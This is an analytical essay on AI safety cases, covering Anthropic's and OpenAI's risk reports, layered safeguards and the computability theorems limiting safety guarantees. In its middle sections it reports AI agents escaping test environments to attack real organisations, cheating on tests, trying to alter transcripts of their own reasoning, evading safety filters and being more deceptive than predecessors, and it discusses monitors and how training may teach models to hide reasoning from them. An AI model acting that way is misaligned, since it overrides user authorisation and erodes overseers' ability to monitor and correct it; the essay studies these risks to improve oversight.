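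The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the test results are the right ones. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. A model's failure in 50 hacking exercises, for example, would support that claim only if the exercises were no harder than real attacks, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model didn't deliberately underperform.

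A reviewer could accept all the evidence in the example above and still reject the case. The company is running the test to learn how good the model is at breaking into systems, so it can't assume that the model is worse than the hackers.

### Incapable, contained or trustworthy

Much of the work on AI safety cases builds on a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors. The paper groups safety arguments by the reason the system does no harm. The simplest reason is that the system lacks the ability. For example, a chatbot that cannot write a working program will not hack into a bank's computers, whatever its goals are.

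Arguments from inability get weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, no longer relies on such an argument for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so it relies on filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. It calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible".

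For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that its models are not capable enough to be dangerous. Part of its evidence is a harmless exercise in which a model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to fall short of the threshold for novel weapons, delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. This is fair evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model, but a model that fails for this reason may succeed after a modest improvement. Five weeks later, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold.

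The next type of argument is that the system is contained. It might be able to do harm, and might even try, but isolation, monitoring and human checks would stop it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have sketched a safety case of this type. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but the containment has to improve as fast as the model does.

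If a model could get past its containment, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy and would not use that ability to do harm. The evidence comes from how the model was trained, how it behaves in tests, and what researchers can find in its internal activity. Much of that evidence loses its value if the model can tell when it is being tested. Clymer and his co-authors add a last type of argument, deference, in which people accept the judgement of AI advisers they have good reason to trust. Anthropic already has Claude review its assessments of the risk that Claude poses, but it does not rest its safety case on that review.

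### Four safeguards and one shared cause

Most real safety cases combine these arguments, so that harm requires several things to go wrong. If four safeguards each miss one in ten attempts at harm, and they fail independently, the probability that all four miss the same attempt is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all four safeguards at once. The probability that all four fail becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%, and the shared cause accounts for 99% of it. A fifth safeguard of the same quality would reduce the total only to 1.001%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would almost halve the total.

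Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal a shared cause of failure. A few hundred trials will show that a safeguard misses about one attempt in ten, but testers have to run all four together to learn how often an attempt gets past all of them. Showing with 95% confidence that this combined rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts with none getting through, and the attempts would have to resemble those a real model would make.

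Shared causes of failure are easy to find in AI companies' safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which AI classifiers send flagged activity to automated investigators. It also reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Monitors and agents from the same model family may well have the same blind spots.

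Training can also link two safeguards. Monitors often read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If the program that scores the model's work also sees this reasoning, training may teach the model to leave out anything incriminating, which gives the monitor less to find. OpenAI therefore advises against showing the reasoning to automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

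The one-in-10,000 figure is also per attempt, so the risk grows if the agent can keep trying. If staff notice the first blocked attempt and shut the agent down, the total stays near one in 10,000. The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the quality of the safeguards. When a critical security boundary has likely been breached, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

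### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic publishes its argument in risk reports that cover all its current models, and updates it in a system card with each release. The misalignment risk it considers is that a model acts in a way that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. People would have to rely heavily on the model, and it would need wide access to sensitive systems and at least a moderate ability to hide what it is doing.

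Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about this danger on eight claims. The last column below sorts them by Clymer's types, though Anthropic did not label them this way.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Inability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Trustworthiness |
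| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low | Trustworthiness |
| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Containment |
| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Containment |
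| The threats considered | Sufficient | – |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low | – |

Anthropic grades all eight claims in words. The summaries of its system cards also describe the overall risk in words, with no probability, time period or unit.

Phrases like "very unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that the first and fourth make unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely, that the second and third make it somewhat unlikely, and that overall it is "very unlikely". If "unlikely" means that a reader who started at even odds and saw only that line of evidence would end at 10%, and "somewhat unlikely"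 means 30%, then four independent lines should bring the reader to about 0.2%. But if all four depend on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, together they may be little stronger than the best one alone, and the reader should stay near 10%.

The sixth claim applies if such misalignment exists. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is either about 0.09% or about 4%. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both figures, which differ by a factor of more than 40.

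Anthropic reports that while its staff were using Opus 5, monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a rate of minor misconduct takes judgement, and the system card's summary gives no numerical estimate.

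The overall rating for Opus 5 was "very low", the same grade Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. The autonomy assessment also referred back to an earlier one of a model called Mythos Preview. Reusing an assessment makes sense when models are similar, but any mistake in it then affects every later assessment that relies on it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that models now score so highly on the autonomy tests that the tests can no longer tell them apart, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

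### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic published that rating on 24 July 2026. About a week later, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in the month. According to Eastern Eye, the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing.

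In each case the testers assumed that the model could reach only the test environment. In Anthropic's incidents, outside contractors provided the environments, which were misconfigured and let the models reach the internet. Anthropic later found that it was also struggling to check its own training environments as quickly as new ones appeared. At OpenAI, the agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them.

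OpenAI said it had intentionally left other safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and filters that it uses on public versions, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Testers have a good reason for this, since they want to know the most a model can do and a filter that blocks hacking would hide it. But it removes layers from the safety case. In the example with four safeguards, switching off two raises the chance of failure from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If the monitor then misses what is happening, as OpenAI's did, isolation is the only safeguard left.

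Isolation alone is also a poor safeguard during a hacking test. A model that is better at breaking into computers is more likely to escape from the one it is tested on, so isolation is least reliable for the models best at hacking, whose results matter most.

These incidents refute the claim that the tests were isolated. They do not show that the models were trying to take control of anything, and Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on the test. But a model with worse aims could have used the same misconfigured network. A written safety case might have helped, because it would have stated that the environment had no internet connection, and someone could have checked that before the test began.

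### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the risk remained low.

Opus 5.5 therefore has a worse rating than Opus 5, although it got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. METR and the firm Frontier Design also tested it before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It is reasonable for the rating to be worse despite the better audit score, because the incidents gave people less reason to trust the assessment as a whole, and the audit is only one part of it.

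Anthropic also deserves credit for changing the rating in response to bad news. But outsiders can't tell how much it changed, because the wording would fit a move from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 0.1% to 1%. The rating also doesn't cover misuse. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

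Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. This is compatible with the "low" rating, which concerns the models Anthropic has now.

### OpenAI's cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A model can do damage during training. Eight days earlier, an OpenAI model in training had used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and the company had paused training of its most capable models.

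OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set a level of test recognition at which work must stop. The guidelines also ask developers to use their strongest models to look for holes in the isolation, and to store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. The last precaution addresses a real problem. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to modify transcripts of their own reasoning.

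Under the guidelines, several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

OpenAI sets no limit on the probability of harm in its opening statement of the approach. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody fully anticipated. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the measures would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

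By November OpenAI had carried out some of them. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and a central system called Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. For frontier research, all requests to the models fail while Control Room is down. This removes one shared cause of failure, because an attacker can't keep the models running by disabling Control Room.

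OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company relies on different layers of protection during training and after release. During training, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. After release, the model needs access to the world to be useful, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment and on controls built into the product. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

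### Cases written to confirm safety

A safety case can look thorough and still miss a fatal fault. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that should have identified this danger.

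The Nimrod Review, the 2009 report of an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the work as a paper exercise. When BAE Systems presented the job as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not catch the problem.

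No AI company has close to 30 years of operating experience with one design. But a developer can make a similar mistake when it carries an old model's rating over to a new one, or when it treats the lack of a disaster so far as evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's rule about agents may add to the danger. If every research task of this kind needs an approved case, reviewers will see a great many and be tempted to approve them by habit.

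Nancy Leveson, the engineer who tested separately written programs with John Knight, criticised safety cases in 2011 on more general grounds, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. Haddon-Cave similarly suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea, but that Clymer and colleagues still recommend reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases.

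One way to tell whether a safety process does more than confirm that systems are safe is to check whether it ever stops a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. This is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce unwelcome results. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

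OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to challenge its work. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence against any of these claims would damage OpenAI's argument.

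OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approved of the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### What AI developers leave out

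Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting most of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases have mostly focused on whether to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to block release, and argues that it is safe to deploy. Choices about training data, about a new architecture, or about whether a model's reasoning stays readable get much less attention, although they can remove a hazard altogether.

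Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers have not properly settled what they are protecting people from. Clymer and his co-authors count harm as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do damage on that scale, and who decides that. In established industries, regulations and standards settle many of these questions. Offshore oil operators in Britain have had to produce safety cases under a 1992 law, and carmakers can follow an international standard for their electronics.

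A conventional safety case also records the residual risk, which remains after every precaution, and names someone responsible for accepting it or paying to reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for dangerous knowledge about weapons. Developers can't remove all of it from the training data, so they train the model to refuse. Because people can sometimes get around the refusals, developers add another method to catch some of what the refusals miss, and someone then has to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

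The structure of their sketch makes evidence easier for a reviewer to find and question, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. For example, they cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment on covert actions, in which the improvement may have come partly from the models recognising the tests.

OpenAI's proposals address part of this criticism because they require a safety case before training continues and name the people responsible for it. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, the company was requiring one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, which is closer to a safety case that covers the system's whole life.

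### Whether high assurance is within reach

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. As an example of high assurance, he suggested a thorough argument that a company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. If the company trained 20 frontier systems in that time, each with a separate risk, the average risk per system would have to be below about one in 8,000. The four safeguards with a 1% chance of failing together from a shared cause would leave a risk about 80 times higher than that if a system made even one serious attempt at catastrophe.

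Greenblatt thinks a company would need much stronger security and a much better way of detecting misalignment than anyone has now, and that getting them could take years. He doubts that a company in a race would voluntarily wait that long. He also thinks that asking staff to write arguments for safety distorts their judgement, and would rather they gathered evidence and stated the risk frankly.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long shared Greenblatt's worry about judgement and call the result "paper safety". They propose that the same people collect evidence about risks throughout development, so that the case reports what they found. This answers the worry about distorted judgement well, but it doesn't address the schedule. A company that follows the aviation industry's best practice may still honestly conclude that it can't show the risk to be low enough.

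A more practical defence is that layers can reduce risk well before anyone can calculate by how much. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test because the engineers knew about the attack when they built the system, and agents aware of the new monitors might have behaved differently.

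The September incident is better evidence because nobody planned it. The isolation failed again, two months after the first attack, but this time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One layer worked when another failed, as intended. But this was a single success against a model that was querying a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how well monitors would work against a more capable model that was trying to avoid them. Alan Chan, also of GovAI, said that the AI tools investigators had used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case were "super, super unreliable".

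The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Greenblatt's commercial argument. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in three months and gave up a planned release. But the September pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of stopping as a reason for common standards. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies could compare perplexity scores, but perplexity measures capability, so developers would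 still need a separate argument that a model below the threshold was safe.

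## Arguments that safety cannot be guaranteed in principle

Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases in time. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks more time would not help, because nobody can guarantee the safety of a system more capable than people. Whether his claim rules out such a system being very unlikely to cause catastrophe depends on what counts as a guarantee.

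### A perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy laid out his argument in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, broke it down into premises, of which the main ones are:

1. Advanced AI systems keep changing. They learn, will eventually rewrite their own code, and deal with people who mean harm.
2. One failure may be fatal. Someone whose credit card number falls into a hacker's hands gets a new card, but humanity would get no second chance.
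3. Nobody has ever built complex software without errors and kept it that way.
4. Lasting control would require "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs", and then a century or more without any.

He concludes that lasting control would take a "perpetual safety machine", and that this is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Asked about his well-known figure of more than 99% for the chance of extinction in a September interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that it expresses this impossibility and that the nines do not correspond to any measured property of a model. The figure also assumes that somebody builds general superintelligence, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's or Hinton's forecasts.

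The comparison with perpetual motion illustrates his conclusion but doesn't support it. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, which have survived every test. No known law implies that software must eventually do harm. The premise about errors is also too broad, because it covers harmless errors as well as catastrophic ones. It can be possible to prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, even if the program has hundreds of other errors. Similarly, an AI that makes mistakes is acceptable if none of them is catastrophic.

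The premise that a powerful AI will keep changing is partly a forecast. *designing for perpetual control* quotes Yampolskiy describing a system "rewriting code indefinitely". Developers today usually fix a language model's weights before release and bring out a new version some months later. They could check each version, or stop at one they trust.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he expects people to face it eventually. He grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified. He would also keep narrow tools, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold.

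The same paper argues that control and safety conflict. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A car with more discretion pulls over at the next rest stop, and one with complete discretion drives to the gym because it calculates that the passenger needs exercise. People who keep control can give dangerous orders, but letting the system override them reduces their control. This conflict is real but mild where catastrophe is concerned, because a system could obey nearly every order and refuse those that would kill millions. Its users would lose little control that they should have.

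Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist about AI safety, who objects that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has proved the problem solvable either. That is a good reason not to assume a solution exists, but to show that none does, he needs a principle that rules one out, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. The best candidates come from the theory of computation.

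### Why no checker is right about every program

Imagine a checker that reads any program and reports, always correctly and in finite time, whether the program will ever open a certain valve. A programmer can defeat it with three instructions:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If it answers "opens the valve", stop.
3. Otherwise, open the valve.

Whichever answer the checker gives is wrong, so no such checker can exist. The argument relies on a program that examines its own code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the program only has to copy the code from the computer's memory.

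Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalises this result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem applies to "never harms a human" if somebody can define harm precisely. It doesn't apply to "contains a loop", which describes how a program is written rather than what it does.

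Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, reached a similar result for harm through the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for every program and input. The new proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.
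2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
3. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can reveal that in every case, Harm cannot exist.

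Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one action that harms humans. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Their theorem is that no such strategy is computable.

### What the theorem leaves open

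The words "lets it act otherwise" in the definition mean that a gatekeeper that blocks some harmless programs doesn't count as containment. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that never blocks a harmless program and never approves a harmful one, but safety requires only that it never approve a harmful one. A gatekeeper can do this by blocking everything it can't prove harmless, as long as its proofs are sound and describe the real world, though it will also block some harmless programs.

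The assumption about superintelligence is also weaker than it looks, because an ordinary laptop can run any program too, given enough memory. Safety depends on what a machine is built to do with that ability. Suppose a program runs T and then prints a zero, and contains no instruction that could open the valve. Nobody has a general method for telling whether it will print the zero, but it will clearly never open the valve. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* overlooks this distinction when it infers from Turing's theorem and related work by the logician Kurt Gödel that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. There may be no general method for answering some questions about such a model, but those need not be the questions that matter for safety.

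An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate practical difficulty now shows that a problem with no general solution can still have many solvable cases. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of the same size that eventually stop. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record holder among machines with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. Larger machines are far harder, and the six-state record at the time of the paper was more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols.

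A designer can therefore choose a program that is easy to prove things about. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this won't help with superintelligence, because people will write it in a general-purpose language and give it the state of the world as input. They think problems such as epidemics and climate change require both. The point about languages is weak, since the verified operating system core seL4 is written in a general-purpose language. The point about input is better, but it restates the difficulty of building a sound world model, and the halting problem doesn't add to that difficulty.

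### Programs built to be provable

Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result but draw the opposite practical conclusion. They propose building systems from a few components with a proven property, combined only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with any finite number of layers always finishes. This proves the property for infinitely many networks without examining each one.

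A program that always finishes can in principle be tested on every input of a fixed length, but inputs of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would require roughly 10³⁰¹ tests. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A separate function, called the judge, checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs then always pass the judge's check, whatever the network inside it does.

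This approach has major drawbacks. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given, though they concede that defining it is the main practical difficulty. The judge must also run on every output, and the defaults make the system less accurate. Every computation has to finish. Language models meet this requirement by cutting off an answer after a set length, but an agent runs the model in a loop that may have no natural end. Even if the judge has approved each of an agent's outputs, it hasn't necessarily approved their combined effect.

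Melo and colleagues suggest giving agents a counter that forces them into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They would allow about 32 such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. But a counter stops only the program it controls. According to Koçak and colleagues, one of Yampolskiy's premises is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere. Those parts could keep running after the counter stops the main program.

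Melo and colleagues also propose giving the AI a penalty that grows over time. If no outcome is worth more than 100 points and the penalty after t hours is eᵗ points, every outcome is a net loss after about 4.6 hours. They say this guarantees that the system will stop. The guarantee holds only if the system actually pursues that score, which people worried about misalignment doubt.

Their paper shows that Rice's theorem doesn't make provable safety impossible, but it doesn't show that a system restricted in this way could be a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that making alignment decidable is not the same as achieving it.

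### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that is harder to avoid by choosing a better design, since it covers any AI system that is itself a program. It depends on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
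- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Their proof uses a program that queries an AI system, A, about whether the program itself always stops. The program runs forever if A answers yes and stops at once otherwise. An accurate A can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that the program stops, even though A can't answer yes.

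A similar trick works on people, using the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence." If Alice never says anything false, she can't assert it, so it is true, and her friend Bob can say so. By the definition above, Alice falls short of human-level reasoning, although she may be better than Bob at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining A to handle the original program doesn't remove the limit, because somebody can write a new program about the retrained version.

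The result holds for real computers, which have limited time and memory, as well as for idealised machines. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program and prove in a few lines that it does not stop within the limit. An accurate, trusted system must decline to say whether the program stops in time unless the system runs for nearly the whole limit.

They extend the result to checking whether programs enter harmful states. They construct a program that does harm if A classifies it as harmless and otherwise does nothing. If A is accurate, it gives no answer. If A is part of a guardrail that blocks every program it can't clear as harmless, the guardrail blocks this one, which would have done no harm. The system remains accurate and its users can still trust it, but they can't run this one unusual program.

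### Perfect guarantees and one in a million

These theorems rule out different kinds of perfection:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A checker that is right about every program | A checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe |
| Containment theorem | Control that blocks every harmful run and no harmless one | Control that also blocks some harmless runs |
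| Accuracy theorem | An accurate, trusted system that can solve everything people can | An accurate, trusted system that sometimes declines to answer |
| Calibration theorem | A system that gives roughly correct probabilities and always answers | A system that gives roughly correct probabilities and sometimes declines |

The last row comes from a version of Panigrahy and Sharan's result that replaces certainty with probability. The system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true values. Even so, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, yet the system always declines to answer about it. Allowing for probabilities therefore doesn't remove the limit, but the system still fails by not answering.

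None of the four results implies that the risk from a given system must exceed one in a million, or any other number. Alfonseca and colleagues describe their result as a limit on using one AI to guarantee a "null" risk of catastrophe from another, and note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They add that superintelligence may not deserve the same practical confidence, and that computability theory cannot settle whether it does.

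A capable AI might search for the rare programs that a checker gets wrong, which is a serious problem if the checker approves programs when it is unsure. If the checker rejects them instead, the AI can't find an unsafe program that it will approve unless there is a mistake in the checker itself, its specification or its world model. The theorems are therefore a good reason to build checkers that reject programs when unsure, rather than to give up on checking.

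*The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to extend the impossibility argument to systems that are allowed a small chance of failure. It claims that verification becomes explosively difficult once the acceptable error rate is as low as one in a billion, and that policies this safe are a vanishingly small share of all policies. That share matters only if developers choose policies at random. Programs that sort a list correctly are also a vanishingly small share of all programs, yet students routinely write them. A proof also doesn't have to get harder as the acceptable error rate falls, since the proof about the pressure tank covers every sequence of readings at once.

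*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) points out that even a proof that an AI's goals are safe may justify high confidence but not a probability of 100%. Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) allows for "a probabilistically safe system" at best, and Bengio asks only for such a system. The two therefore disagree about whether it is good enough. Yampolskiy thinks it isn't, and wrote in 2020 that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when the risks are existential.

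### Small risks over endless time

His best reason is that a superintelligence has to remain safe for as long as it exists. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an impossibility proof would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. The argument therefore depends on whether the total risk from all those rounds can stay small.

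If the annual risk of catastrophe stays constant, catastrophe becomes almost certain given enough time. At a risk of one in a million a year, the chance reaches 50% after about 693,000 years. Over the hundred years that Yampolskiy mentioned to Fridman, it is only about one in 10,000. *The Alignment Trap* gets a much more alarming result by counting decisions. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, fails on average about every 11.6 days. That calculation treats every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in a billion were catastrophic, the average wait would be about 32 million years. Nobody knows the true fraction, so neither figure is much use for estimating the risk from a real system.

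If the yearly risk falls, there is some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if it falls fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at one in a million and falls by 1% a year, the total is about one in 10,000. If the risk is instead 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the total has no limit. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, although its probability is about 5% after a century and doesn't reach 50% for some 10³⁰ years.

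The yearly risk can fall even if nobody improves the system. If the only danger is a flaw present from the start, each year without a catastrophe makes the flaw less likely, and the total risk never exceeds the original chance of the flaw. Replacing the system every year with a new design that carries the same independent risk removes that limit. Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on his premise that AI keeps changing. His claim that risk accumulates holds if each new version brings a new risk and those risks don't shrink fast enough.

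*AI Safety* (2024) gives reasons to expect safety measures to fail. They depend on fallible people who write the code, set the rules and shut down the power. And if an AI's ability to prevent harm grows alongside its ability to cause harm, chance will sometimes put the second ahead. How serious this is depends on how evenly matched the two abilities are. Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead and gains or loses one step a year. With even odds, it is certain to lose its lead eventually. With a 60% chance of gaining each year, its chance of ever losing the lead is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Fluctuations alone don't make catastrophe inevitable, but safety has to keep improving faster on average than the danger grows.

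Another problem with the argument from endless time is that it also applies to a world without AI. Asteroids and volcanoes pose some risk to humanity every year, so if that risk stays constant, extinction is eventually certain. The useful comparison is between the risk with a given AI system and the risk without it, over a period that people's decisions can affect.

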